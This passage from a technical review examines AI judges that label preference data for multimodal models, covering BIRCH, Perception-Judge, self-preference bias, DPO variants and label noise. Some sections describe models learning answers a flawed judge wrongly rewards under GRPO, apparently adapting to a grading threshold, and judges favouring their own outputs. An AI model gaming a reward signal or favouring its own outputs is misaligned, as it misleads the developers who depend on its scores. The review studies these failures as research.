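Over half of each judge's errors were of the second kind, which a better vision encoder alone would probably not fix. Informativeness bias can't explain most of these errors either, because the two versions of each response contain about the same amount of detail. The judges seem to have accepted the response's description of the image over their own, which the team calls response anchoring.

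The split is approximate, because a judge can guess the right answer to a question or answer it correctly without noticing the detail that the team altered. Either case would count as the judge having seen the detail.

The judges' accuracy exceeded 80% when the altered response also contained faulty reasoning, over ten points higher than with visual errors alone. A judge can detect faulty reasoning from the text, so tests that combine both kinds of error can overstate how much it relies on the image.

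### BIRCH: correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues' remedy, BIRCH, requires the judge to check both answers against the image before it chooses between them:

1. The judge corrects each answer. It fixes details that contradict the image and removes unsupported ones, with a note explaining why.
2. It merges the two corrected answers into a single text, the anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor, with the image still available, and chooses the better one.

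In one of the paper's examples, an answer identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747, which the image doesn't confirm. The corrected version says "a commercial airliner" and notes that the exact model is uncertain. The judge can then detect from the text that the original answer claimed too much.

The team also tried two simpler ways of giving GPT-4o a reference. In the first, GPT-4o wrote its own answer and compared the candidates with it. This raised its accuracy on conflicting pairs from 26.3% to 31.8% but lowered it on the other pairs from 85.3% to 80.7%, because GPT-4o rejected true details that its own answer had left out. For example, when a candidate correctly described where some "No Entry" signs stood, GPT-4o called the description speculative.

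In the second, GPT-4o captioned the image first, which slightly lowered its overall accuracy. A caption of the park photograph didn't mention whether a name was visible, so the judge still accepted the invented one. Caption-based judges have the same two problems with missing details. BIRCH avoids them by starting from the candidates, so the anchor covers each detail the candidates mention.

The table shows accuracy in per cent with and without BIRCH.

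| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge | With BIRCH | VL-RewardBench | With BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 75.8 | 61.1 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6 | 73.4 | 57.6 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 | 75.1 | 59.5 | 64.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2 | 59.5 | 44.8 | 47.3 |

Across all eight judges, the gains ranged from 2.6 to 9.8 points. They were small for the older LLaVA models, which often can't correct the answers because they misread the image. On average, GPT-5 rated the correctness of LLaVA-1.5-13B's anchors at 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's anchors at 4.4, compared with 3.1 and 3.2 for the two original answers.

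BIRCH reduces the bias but does not remove it. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.8 points, and its accuracy on conflicting pairs rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below chance. Over 100 pairs with the benchmark's mix, GPT-4o with BIRCH would choose the more detailed answer in about 79, down from 82. Its labels would contain fewer errors, but most would still favour the more detailed answer.

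The remaining failures arise at both stages. In one case, a chart showed 5,200 million likes and one answer said 5.2 million. GPT-4o copied the wrong number into the anchor and then chose the wrong answer. In another, the anchor was right, but the judge still preferred a more detailed answer that never said what the balloon in question contained.

The first two steps take one extra pass through the model. With LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on a single A100 graphics processor, the time per preference pair rose from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds. For 100,000 pairs, that would add about 100 hours of processor time.

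### Perception-Judge: training on altered visual details

Park and colleagues trained the judge instead of adding a step to the judging process. They started with preferred responses from an existing dataset and kept those that matched the known correct answer. For each one, a model listed a few visual details that the answer relied on and wrote two worse versions of the response. The first version changed visual details but kept the reasoning, and the second also added a reasoning error.

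For the photograph of the woman with the brown dog, the question might be how many animals there are. The three responses could then be:

- Correct: "A brown dog is lying at her feet and no other animal is in view, so there is one."
- Altered detail: "A brown dog and a white dog are lying at her feet, so there are two."
- Altered detail and faulty reasoning: "A brown dog and a white dog are lying at her feet, so there are three."

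The judge scores all three and learns through GRPO to rank them in this order. Its reward is 1 for the correct order, 2/3 if one of the three pairs is the wrong way round, 1/3 if two are, and 0 if the order is reversed or the output is in the wrong format.

Training Flex-Judge-VL-7B on about 3,000 such examples produced Perception-Judge and raised accuracy at recognising altered details from 76.6% to 85.7%. Both kinds of failure became less common. But the test used the same kind of artificial errors as the training.

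The improvement on ordinary responses was much smaller. On MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs without ties, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 64.5%. In a separate comparison that used 10,000 training examples for each method, accuracy reached 64.1% with ordinary preference pairs, 64.4% with pairs containing altered details, and 64.8% with altered details and the ranking reward. Most of the general improvement therefore came from further training on preferences of any kind.

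Park and colleagues also report that Perception-Judge is comparable to GPT-4o at scoring single responses, with an average correlation with human scores of 0.466, compared with 0.439 for GPT-4o. The two averages seem to have been calculated differently, since the mean across the 14 datasets matches the reported 0.439 for GPT-4o but is 0.35 for Perception-Judge.

Neither team trained another model on preference data labeled by its improved judge, so these experiments don't show whether BIRCH or Perception-Judge reduces hallucination in a trained model. Better agreement with people makes a reduction plausible but doesn't guarantee it. In the RLAIF-V experiments, two sets of labels with similar human agreement led to quite different hallucination rates.

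### Answer order and self-preference

Some verdicts depend on which answer comes first. *MLLM-Bench* showed GPT-4V the same pairs in both orders, and GPT-4V made the same choice in 80.3% of cases. In the rest, it chose the second answer slightly more often than the first. Flex-Judge's models tend to choose the first answer and declare fewer ties than people do.

Developers can reduce position bias by judging each pair in both orders and dropping pairs with conflicting verdicts. With GPT-4V's consistency, they would need twice as many judgements and lose about a fifth of the pairs. This doesn't help with informativeness bias, because the same answer is more detailed in either order.

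Self-preference is harder to measure, because a strong model's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 multimodal models caption 4,500 images and then score all 54,000 captions. They adjusted for how generous each judge was and compared the judges' scores for the same model's captions. If a model rates its own captions highly only because they are good, the other judges should rate them about as highly.

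All 12 models rated their own captions higher than the panel did on average. InternVL2.5-8B, an open model, showed the strongest self-preference, at 3.02 standard deviations above the average, close to the maximum of about 3.3 possible with 12 judges. Because this measure is in standard deviations, a difference of a few points can look large if the other judges agree closely. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own caption much higher than the other judges did, although the caption contained a hallucination.

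Some models also favoured related models. LLaVA-1.5, for example, gave high scores to other LLaVA models, which the team attributes to shared components and training data. This could distort datasets such as VLFeedback, where the responses come from many models. A general preference for one model affects both responses in a pair equally if that model produced both.

Self-preference could still matter when a model judges its own answers. Koyama and colleagues suspect that judges favour text they would be likely to generate, which would make such a model more likely to reward its usual mistakes.

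Combining several judges reduces the problem. When the team selected judges from the 12 and fitted a weight to each, the combined score had less self-preference and agreed with people about as well. But running several judges on every response takes more compute, and they may all score detailed answers higher.

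## Turning verdicts into training data

A judge affects a model only through the training data that developers build from its verdicts. How much the model improves also depends on which answers the judge compares, how often developers replace those answers, and which loss they use in training.

### Sampling both answers from one model

DPO can learn differences in style as well as accuracy, so RLAIF-V has the model being trained write all the candidate answers. The image, question and sampling settings stay the same, and only the random seed changes. One answer might describe a brown dog and another a white dog in otherwise similar words, so the model learns little from the pair except the dog's colour.

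To test this, Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on three sets of pairs built from the same instructions in the human-corrected RLHF-V dataset.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Descriptions with object hallucination | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's own | LLaVA's own | 10.1% | 80.1% |
| Corrected by people | LLaVA's own | 25.7% | 73.3% |
| Corrected by people | Another model's | 28.5% | 76.4% |

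The corrected answers were better than LLaVA's own, but training on them worked less well than training on LLaVA's answers. The team suspects that LLaVA learned superficial features of the human-edited text. The corrections may also have included details that LLaVA couldn't perceive. The test only compared sampled answers with human-edited ones, so it doesn't show what happens when the answers come from several models, as in VLFeedback.

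The pairs can come from a model other than the one being trained. Pairs sampled from OmniLMM, a 12B model, also reduced hallucination in four other models, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself. Some of these models had more room to improve. LLaVA 1.5 7B started with object hallucinations in 54.5% of its descriptions, compared with 19.4% for OmniLMM. But both answers in each pair still came from one model, so their similarity to each other may matter more than their similarity to the trained model's own writing.

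RLAIF-V could form up to 45 pairs of answers with different scores from ten candidates. To save computing time, it randomly keeps at most two pairs per question, and reports only a minor loss in performance.

### Keeping length out of the comparison

Counting rejected claims favours short answers, so Yu and colleagues drop pairs in which the preferred answer is too short, until the average difference in length is less than one word.

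This filter balances length only across the whole dataset, so a preferred answer that is 20 words shorter than the rejected one can remain if another preferred answer is 20 words longer than its alternative. The filter also counts words rather than claims, so an answer could still win by filling its space with opinions, which the judge never checks.

A judge that favours detail would need the opposite filter, which drops pairs where the preferred answer is too long. That would solve only part of the problem, because GPT-4o still strongly favoured the more informative answer when Zou and colleagues made the answers nearly equal in length.

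### Writing rejected answers on purpose

Developers can avoid the judge altogether by producing answers that should be wrong. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024) do this in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*. They use accurate existing descriptions as the preferred answers, many of them by GPT-4V, and create rejected answers in three ways:

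- They remove the parts of the image that the model pays most attention to, so that it describes the picture from less relevant parts.
- They cut the last two sentences from a good long description and have the model continue it, repeating this three times, because models invent more as their answers grow longer.
- They put a false statement about the image before the question, which misleads the model into a wrong answer.

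Training LLaVA 1.5 7B on about 22,000 such pairs lowered the share of its AMBER descriptions that contained a hallucination from 35.1% to 15.8%. The share of annotated objects that it mentioned fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 50.2%. The preferred and rejected answers had different authors, so a large improvement doesn't require the two answers to match in style.

*Harnessing Synthetic Preference Data for Enhancing Temporal Understanding of Video-LLMs* (Vani, Jena and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to the order of events. GPT-4o-mini first writes a question and answer from descriptions of a video's scenes in the right order. It then answers the same question from the same descriptions in shuffled order, and this answer becomes the rejected one. For the omelette clip, the rejected answer might have the man pour the eggs before beating them.

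Further training LLaVA-Hound on these pairs improved its results on all seven benchmarks, including a gain of 5 percentage points on the Perception Test, which covers changes over time. These benchmarks measure video understanding rather than hallucination. The method can also mislabel answers, because both answers may be correct if shuffling leaves the two relevant scenes in the same order.

### LLaVA-Hound's training experiments

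For LLaVA-Hound, Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler way to avoid using a judge, called self-play. They marked every reference answer as preferred and every answer from the model as rejected. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of questions. ChatGPT wrote the questions from video captions and graded the answers.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 66.1% |
| DPO with ChatGPT's verdicts | 75.5% |
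| Self-play | 62.8% |
| DPO with ChatGPT's verdicts, lower learning rate | 69.8% |
| DPO with ChatGPT's verdicts, connector also trained | 70.9% |

Self-play lowered accuracy by about 3 points. ChatGPT accepted about two thirds of the SFT model's answers on these tests, so self-play probably labeled many good answers as rejected. Training on those labels could teach the model to avoid its own wording, whether or not it was accurate.

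The improvement from DPO also depended heavily on training settings. Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from 5e-7 to 3e-7 removed about 60% of the improvement. Training the connector between the vision encoder and the language model removed almost half. A difference of a few points between two papers' methods could therefore come from their training settings rather than their labels.

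Accuracy on videos from other sources rose during the first two passes through the data and peaked after about 2.5 passes, possibly because wrong labels have more influence later in training.

### Replacing pairs as the model changes

A fixed set of preference pairs becomes less useful as the model changes. Suppose a model often describes bicycles that aren't in the image, so the rejected answer in many of its first pairs mentions a bicycle. After training, the model rarely mentions bicycles but often gets the positions of dogs wrong. The old pairs still train it to avoid bicycles and contain few examples of the new mistake.

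RLAIF-V collects data in four rounds. In each round, the latest model writes new answers to 4,000 questions, the judge scores them, and DPO on the resulting pairs produces the model for the next round.

The judge stays the same in every round, so training on new answers doesn't help with errors it can't detect. If a model makes 100 errors and the judge misses 20, even training that fixed the other 80 would leave 20 errors that the judge marks as correct. Later rounds would need a different judge or human labels to find them.

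### Using the trained model as a scorer

DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, but the trained model's log-ratios can still score answers. Yu and colleagues use the average per token:

$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer $y$. The score is high if training made the answer more likely. For each question, the model writes several answers and the system returns the one with the highest score.

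With 32 answers per question, this lowered the 7B RLAIF-V model's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 10.5% to 6.8%. On MHumanEval, which people grade, the rate fell from 44.5% to 39.7%. With 16 answers, the 12B model's rate fell from 35.6% to 29.5% on MHumanEval but stayed at 4.5% on Object HalBench. Users would have to wait for the extra answers or pay for the computing.

LLaVA-Hound's results show that using a DPO-trained model to score answers doesn't replace training. For one set of questions about MSRVTT videos, Zhang and colleagues sampled answers from the SFT model and had the DPO-trained model choose among them. Accuracy rose from 43.3% with one sample and levelled off at about 62% with 64. The DPO-trained model reached 68.29% when it wrote the answers itself.

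The random sampling explains part of this gap. When the SFT model instead chose the most likely token at each step, it reached 57.8%, so choosing the best of 64 samples gained only about 4 points over its normal output. RLAIF-V chooses among answers from the DPO-trained model, so it benefits from both training and selection.

### Preferences with more than two levels

An ordinary preference pair doesn't record how much better one answer is. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Multi-level Preference for MLLMs*, introduce AMP, which ranks several answers to the same question and trains on every pair of them. For $K$ answers ordered from best, $y_0$, to worst, $y_{K-1}$, the main part of the loss is

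$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=0}^{K-2}\sum_{j=i+1}^{K-1}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x, y_i, y_j).$$

Four ranked answers give six pairs to compare. Pairs that are close in the ranking can teach the model small differences, while pairs that are far apart give it more examples of serious hallucination. AMP also adds a term that makes the best answer more likely, because plain DPO sometimes made both answers in a pair less likely and the model began to repeat words.

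In the main version, LLaVA models of different sizes write the answers, and the team ranks them by model size, assuming that larger models write better answers. An automatic check then compares the phrases in each answer with a reference answer and corrects the order if necessary. The rankings don't come from a judge. The table shows results for a 7B model on the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench.

| Levels | Comparisons per question | Average rating | Hallucination rate |
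|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.69 | 47% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.88 | 42% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.17 | 35% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.96 | 41% |

The team suspects that the fifth level added wrong rankings. Four levels provide six times as many comparisons as two, so the improvement up to four levels may come partly from the extra comparisons rather than from the ranking itself.

When GPT-4V ranked the same four answers instead, the hallucination rate was 44%, compared with 49% for the assumed order and 35% after the automatic check. Ranking by a judge therefore worked, but not as well as comparison with a good reference answer.

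Pairwise verdicts can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which gives no consistent ranking. In a test with three answers per image, this happened for about 14% of the human rankings and 11% of GPT-4V's. Random choices would produce such a cycle 25% of the time. Scoring each answer separately, as RLAIF-V does, avoids these cycles because scores can always be put in a consistent order.

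### Giving some words more weight

In *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) keep binary labels but change how much each word counts. The "uncertainty" in the name of their method, UE-DPO, is the trained model's, not the judge's.

For each token, UE-DPO gives the model a blurred copy of the image and records the token that the model would most likely write next. It then measures how strongly the model favours that guess when it has the clear image:

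$$u_t = z(\hat a_t) - z(a_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the actual token in the answer, $\hat a_t$ is the model's guess from the blurred image, and $z$ is the model's raw score for a token with the clear image. A high $u_t$ means the model still scores its guess above the actual token, which suggests that it isn't using the image well.

The loss is the usual DPO loss with a weight $\lambda_t$ on each token's log-probability under the model being trained:

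$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_t)^{\lambda^w_t}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^w_t)}-\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_t)^{\lambda^l_t}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^l_t)}\right)\right].$$

The labels $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and rejected answers, and each probability depends on the image, the question and the preceding tokens. For the 7B model, uncertain tokens in the preferred answer get a weight of up to 1.3 if they depend little on the image. Uncertain tokens in the rejected answer get a weight as low as 0.7 if they depend on the image, to avoid penalising correct details too heavily. All other tokens keep a weight of 1.

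When trained on the human-corrected RLHF-V data, LLaVA 1.5 7B had a hallucination rate of 48% on MMHal-Bench with UE-DPO and 60% with ordinary DPO. On RLAIF-V's AI-labelled data, the rates were much closer, at 37% and 38%. UE-DPO's weights may have less to improve there, since the two answers in each RLAIF-V pair have a similar style.

The extra weight could also teach the model to guess. In one example, UE-DPO increases the weight on a phrase about people in the distant background. The people are there, but the team acknowledges that they may be too small for the model to perceive. In that case, training can only make the model more willing to mention people it can't see. Wrong labels carry a similar risk. If the preferred answer about the omelette says "fork" and the image doesn't support that word, UE-DPO may give the error extra weight.

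### When the model learns without the image

DPO on image data can work about as well without the images. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Bunny, a 3B model, on 10,000 pairs from Silkie that GPT-4V had labelled. When they repeated the training without the images, the model's MMHal-Bench score was similar or slightly better.

The text alone can often explain why one answer is preferred over another. If most preferred answers are more detailed, the model can learn to write more detailed answers without using the image. If the preferred answer in a pair describes a brown dog and the rejected one describes a white dog, the model might learn that brown dogs are more likely in general.

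mDPO adds a second comparison in which the answer stays the same and the image changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l,q)}\right).$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $m_w$ the original image. The other image, $m_l$, is a random crop of less than 20% of the original. If the preferred answer is "A brown dog lies at her feet", the crop might show only part of the bench. The question and answer are the same for both images, so the model can lower this loss only by using the difference between the images.

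A third term, the anchor, penalises the model if the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was before training, which ordinary DPO allows. The full loss adds this term and the previous one to the ordinary DPO loss.

| Model and training | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, descriptions with hallucination | AMBER objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | 58% | 43.0% | 75.6% |
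| Bunny 3B, DPO | 56% | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| Bunny 3B, mDPO | 42% | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 57% | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, DPO | 65% | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, mDPO | 54% | 35.7% | 52.4% |

mDPO hallucinated less than DPO on both models, although Bunny also mentioned fewer of the objects in the images. When domain experts compared Bunny's answers to the MMHal-Bench questions, they rated mDPO's as better or equally good in 89% of cases.

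Like ordinary DPO, mDPO has no way to detect a wrong label.

### Using the judge's score directly as a reward

In ordinary DPO, the judge does all its scoring before training starts. In online reinforcement learning, it scores the model's new answers during training, and those scores determine the next update. This keeps the answers up to date, but it also gives the model many chances to learn answers that the judge wrongly scores highly.

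GRPO can amplify a judge's mistake. Suppose a model writes eight answers about the park photograph. The judge gives seven of them 3 points each and the eighth, which invents a park name, 5 points. GRPO subtracts the average score, 3.25, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.66. The answer with the invented name therefore gets a training signal of +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. The model becomes more likely to invent a name, which gives the judge more such answers to reward.

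Choosing the answer with the highest score can make a rare error more common. If 1% of a model's answers contain an error and the judge always scores those answers highest, the chance that at least one of 64 independent answers contains the error, and is therefore chosen, is $1-0.99^{64}$, or about 47%.

Scoring errors have affected real systems too. LLaVA-RLHF's plain reward model encouraged longer answers, while RLAIF-V's DPO scorer favoured shorter ones. The answer that the DPO scorer ranked best out of 64 was on average 7.7 words shorter than an ordinary sample. Dividing the scores by answer length reversed the bias, making the chosen answers 3.9 words longer than an ordinary sample.

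Quan and colleagues trained their video model with online rewards that came from reference captions instead of a judge. Its yes/no answers improved much more than its captions. This gap shows why a rising reward isn't enough evidence of better answers, though it doesn't prove that the model exploited the rewards.

A different grader can help detect such problems. For LLaVA-Hound, Zhang and colleagues graded the short-answer video tests with three versions of ChatGPT. DPO improved accuracy by 7.2 points when the grader was the version that had labelled the training pairs, and by 8.1 and 9.9 points with the other two. The gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on mistakes specific to the labelling version, although all three could share the same weaknesses. Grading by people or an unrelated judge would be a stronger test.

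### What wrong labels do

If 70% of the labels are right, three pairs in ten train the model in the wrong direction. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same weight, so the three wrong pairs cancel three of the right ones, leaving 40% of the training signal that ten correct pairs would give.

If the errors are random, the model still learns the right preference, but with less confidence. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of reversed labels and $m$ the DPO margin in favour of the better answer. The average loss is

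$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big]+\varepsilon\big[-\log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest at $m=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With 30% of labels reversed, this is about 0.85. At that point, DPO gives a correctly labelled pair a weight of 0.3 and a wrongly labelled one 0.7, because it concentrates on pairs that the model seems to rank badly. Further training can then lower the loss only by memorising individual mistakes.

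Several experiments with text models vary the share of wrong labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models performed almost as well until 30–40% of the labels were reversed. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that DPO's win rate on a planning task against PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, fell from 83.0% with 10% of labels reversed to 79.6% with 30%. A version that also used how strongly the labeller preferred each answer won 84.3% and 81.1% of the time.

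Noise did more damage in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024). As the share of reversed labels rose from 0% to 40%, accuracy at choosing the preferred answer fell from 63.6% to 55.2%, where guessing would give 50%. With Dr. DPO, the paper's alternative loss, accuracy still fell from 66.2% to 58.8%.

These tests mostly reverse labels at random, but a judge's errors usually follow a pattern. Suppose the more detailed answer is better in 60% of pairs, and the judge is always right about these. In the other 40%, the extra detail is false, and the judge is right only 25% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 70%, but its labels on the second group train the model to prefer invented detail. More pairs labeled by the same judge would only strengthen this preference. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulates such errors by making the chance of a reversed label depend on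 features of the pair.

In RLAIF-V's experiments on image models, training on whole-response labels barely reduced object hallucination, although people agreed with about two thirds of the labels. The errors may not have been random, because the correct labels should have produced a clearer improvement if they were, but the real error rate is uncertain.

A loss that corrects for random errors can make systematic ones worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes robust DPO, which uses an estimate of the error rate:

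$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.3$, every pair starts with 2.5 times its usual effect. If the judge's errors are random, this restores the average effect of clean labels. But in the group where the judge is right only 25% of the time, it also makes the push towards invented detail 2.5 times as strong. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the labels are random and there is nothing to learn from them, so the denominator is zero.

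*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) instead estimates which labels are wrong. After a period of ordinary DPO, it compares each pair's margin with the recent average. It mostly keeps the label if the margin is unusually high, reverses it if the margin is unusually low, and treats pairs near the average more like ties. Across 57 combinations of text model, dataset and benchmark, answers from models trained this way beat those from ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next best method.

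This method relies on the model's own preferences, which is risky when the goal is to reduce hallucination. If the model strongly prefers "fork" to "chopsticks", the method may treat a correct label for the omelette clip as an error and reverse it.

A separate factual check can catch preference labels that favor the less factual answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reverses these labels and adds a penalty for factual errors to the loss. For one 14B text model, the hallucination rate was 3.2% with the penalty alone, 3.6% with corrected labels and ordinary direct preference optimization, and 0.8% with both the penalty and corrected labels. Developers of image models could similarly check the claims in each pair of answers and reverse the label if the preferred answer contains more false claims.

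## Whether the trained models hallucinate less

The strongest evidence that AI feedback reduces hallucination comes from human checks of the trained models' answers. In RLAIF-V (Yu et al.), annotators rated responses to the 146 prompts of MHumanEval. LLaVA 1.5 7B, trained on verdicts from the 34B open model LLaVA-NeXT, hallucinated in 44.5% of its responses, down from 67.1%. The rate for OmniLMM, a 12B model that judged its own responses, fell from 52.7% to 35.6%.

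### AI and human feedback side by side

The table shows the share of MHumanEval responses with at least one hallucination. Silkie's starting rate is that of Qwen-VL-Chat, the model it was built on. RLHF-V's starting rate comes from the RLHF-V paper.

| Model | Source of feedback | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V 12B | the model itself | 52.7% | 35.6% |
| RLAIF-V 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 67.1% | 44.5% |
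| Silkie 10B | GPT-4V | 61.0% | 54.1% |
| RLHF-V 13B | human corrections | 74.7% | 55.5% |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | human comparisons | – | 72.6% |

With 146 prompts, each rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The two RLAIF-V models improved by 33 and 25 responses, which is too large a change to attribute to chance. Silkie improved by ten responses, which could be chance, and its final result differs from RLHF-V's by two responses.

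The ratings may also come from different annotators. The rates for RLHF-V and GPT-4V are identical to those in the 2023 RLHF-V paper, so Yu and colleagues probably reused them and collected new ratings only for newer models. If the new annotators were more lenient, that would account for some of RLAIF-V's lead over RLHF-V. Comparing each RLAIF-V model with its own starting point is safer.

Even with perfect ratings, the table wouldn't show whether AI or human feedback works better, because almost everything else differs. The starting rates range from 52.7% to 74.7%. LLaVA-RLHF learned through PPO from comparisons that Sun and colleagues collected only once. RLHF-V used a weighted form of DPO, and about half of its improvement came from changes that involved no corrections. Silkie's pairs contain responses from 12 different models, while RLAIF-V collected new pairs in four rounds of 4,000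 instructions each.

Silkie, which was trained on GPT-4V's verdicts, improved much less than the RLAIF-V models, even though GPT-4V was a stronger model than either RLAIF-V judge. How developers collect and use the verdicts may therefore matter more than whether a person or a model gives them.

### Experiments that keep the starting model fixed

In their work on UE-DPO, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B with ordinary DPO on two public datasets, one with human corrections and the other with AI labels from RLAIF-V. The AMBER column shows the share of image descriptions that contain a hallucination.

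| Training data | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 34.7% |
| 5,700 human-corrected pairs | 60% | 22.9% |
| 16,000 AI-labelled pairs | 38% | 13.4% |

The AI-labelled data worked much better than the human-corrected data, but there was almost three times as much of it. The datasets also differ in that only the human-corrected pairs contain edited answers.

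Yu and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by using the same instructions for both kinds of feedback. Object hallucination fell to 10.1% with AI feedback and 28.5% with the human-corrected data. But the answers still differed, and the team attributes the gap to the answers rather than the labels. They explain that the human-corrected dataset covers only a few models, whose hallucinations have little in common with those of LLaVA 1.5 7B.

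The test of claim checking isolates the effect of the labels better, because it changes only how the AI judge scores the responses. Checking claims separately led to less than half as much object hallucination as scoring whole responses. Label quality clearly matters, but an AI model produced both sets of labels.

*Beyond Seeing* (2026) compares a released set of preference pairs with a filtered version of the same set. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite check each pair against the image, and a pair stays if either judge approves it. A third model, GPT-4.1-mini, checks pairs that have been repaired. The comparison tests whether an AI filter helps, but it can't show whether AI labels can replace human ones. The filter also changes the amount of data as well as its quality. Accepting a pair on one approval is lenient. If each judge wrongly approves 20% of bad pairs, and their mistakes are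 independent, 36% of bad pairs get through. Requiring both approvals would reduce this to 4%.

A controlled test would give the same response pairs to people and to a judge, train two copies of one model on the two sets of labels, and have people rate both models. It could use LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 human-labelled pairs. If a judge agreed with people on 77% of them, as GPT-4V did on pairs without ties in MLLM-as-a-Judge, the two training sets would differ in 2,300 labels. Any difference between the trained models would come from those labels, apart from random variation between training runs.

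For RLAIF-V's own pairs, such a test might show little difference. In a small sample, people agreed with 96.7% of the preferences, counting ties as agreement, so human labels would mostly match those the model already learned from. The AI judge's main advantage may be that it can label new answers in every round without waiting for people. At LLaVA-RLHF's price of 30 cents per comparison, people could label two pairs for each of the 16,000 instructions for about $9,600, but they would have to work in four batches, with training in between. Long descriptions would also cost more to check.

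Yu and colleagues found that adding RLHF-V's human-corrected data to their AI-labelled data reduced object hallucination further, though part of this gain may simply come from having more data.

### Why object hallucination falls faster

Yu and colleagues report that RLAIF-V 7B reduces object hallucination on Object HalBench by 80.7% (from 54.5% to 10.5%) and overall hallucination on MHumanEval by 33.7%, both in relative terms.

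Object HalBench counts only invented objects, and only those in the common categories that COCO labels. If a model calls the brown dog in the park photograph white, or puts it on the bench, the benchmark doesn't count an error. The MHumanEval annotators count these errors too.

When people corrected responses for RLHF-V, 41.2% of their corrections involved objects. If training removed 80.7% of these errors and no others, the number of errors would fall by about a third. The share of responses with an error would usually fall by less, because a response that invents a bicycle and also gets the dog's colour wrong still contains an error once the bicycle is removed. The human ratings therefore suggest that RLAIF-V also reduced some errors other than invented objects, though this assumes that LLaVA makes roughly the same mix of errors.

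The choice of measure also affects the paper's claim that open models can become more trustworthy than GPT-4V. RLAIF-V 7B's object hallucination rate was 10.5%, lower than GPT-4V's 13.6%. But people found hallucinations in nearly as many of its 146 MHumanEval responses (65) as of GPT-4V's (67). The 12B model did better, with 52, although even this difference could be due to chance. On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4V had the lowest hallucination rate of the three.

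### When the grader resembles the judge

Automatic tests can overstate an improvement if their grader favors the same kinds of answers as the judge used in training. RLAIF-V largely avoids this problem because open models provide its training labels, while people, GPT-4 or fixed rules grade its tests.

LLaVA-Hound's test closely resembles its training. Zhang and colleagues built a new video test whose questions and reference answers come from GPT-4V's captions, as they do in the training data. The grader is the same version of ChatGPT that labelled the preference pairs, and it also receives the caption. An answer counts as correct if it scores at least 3 out of 5, the same score an answer needed to become the preferred one in training.

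The results for videos from sources outside the training data suggest that the model adapted to this threshold.

| Videos | Accuracy before DPO | After | Average score before DPO | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD | 66.99% | 73.64% | 3.09 | 3.12 |
| MSRVTT | 57.82% | 68.29% | 2.85 | 2.98 |
| TGIF | 66.13% | 74.00% | 3.07 | 3.12 |

On MSVD, the share of answers scoring 3 or more rose by 6.65 percentage points. If scores are whole numbers, moving that many answers from 2 to 3 would raise the average by about 0.07. The average rose by only 0.03, so either fewer answers must have scored 4 or 5, or more must have scored 1. TGIF shows the same pattern. The training data may explain this, because an answer that scored 3 could be the preferred response as easily as one that scored 5.

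#### Changing the version of ChatGPT

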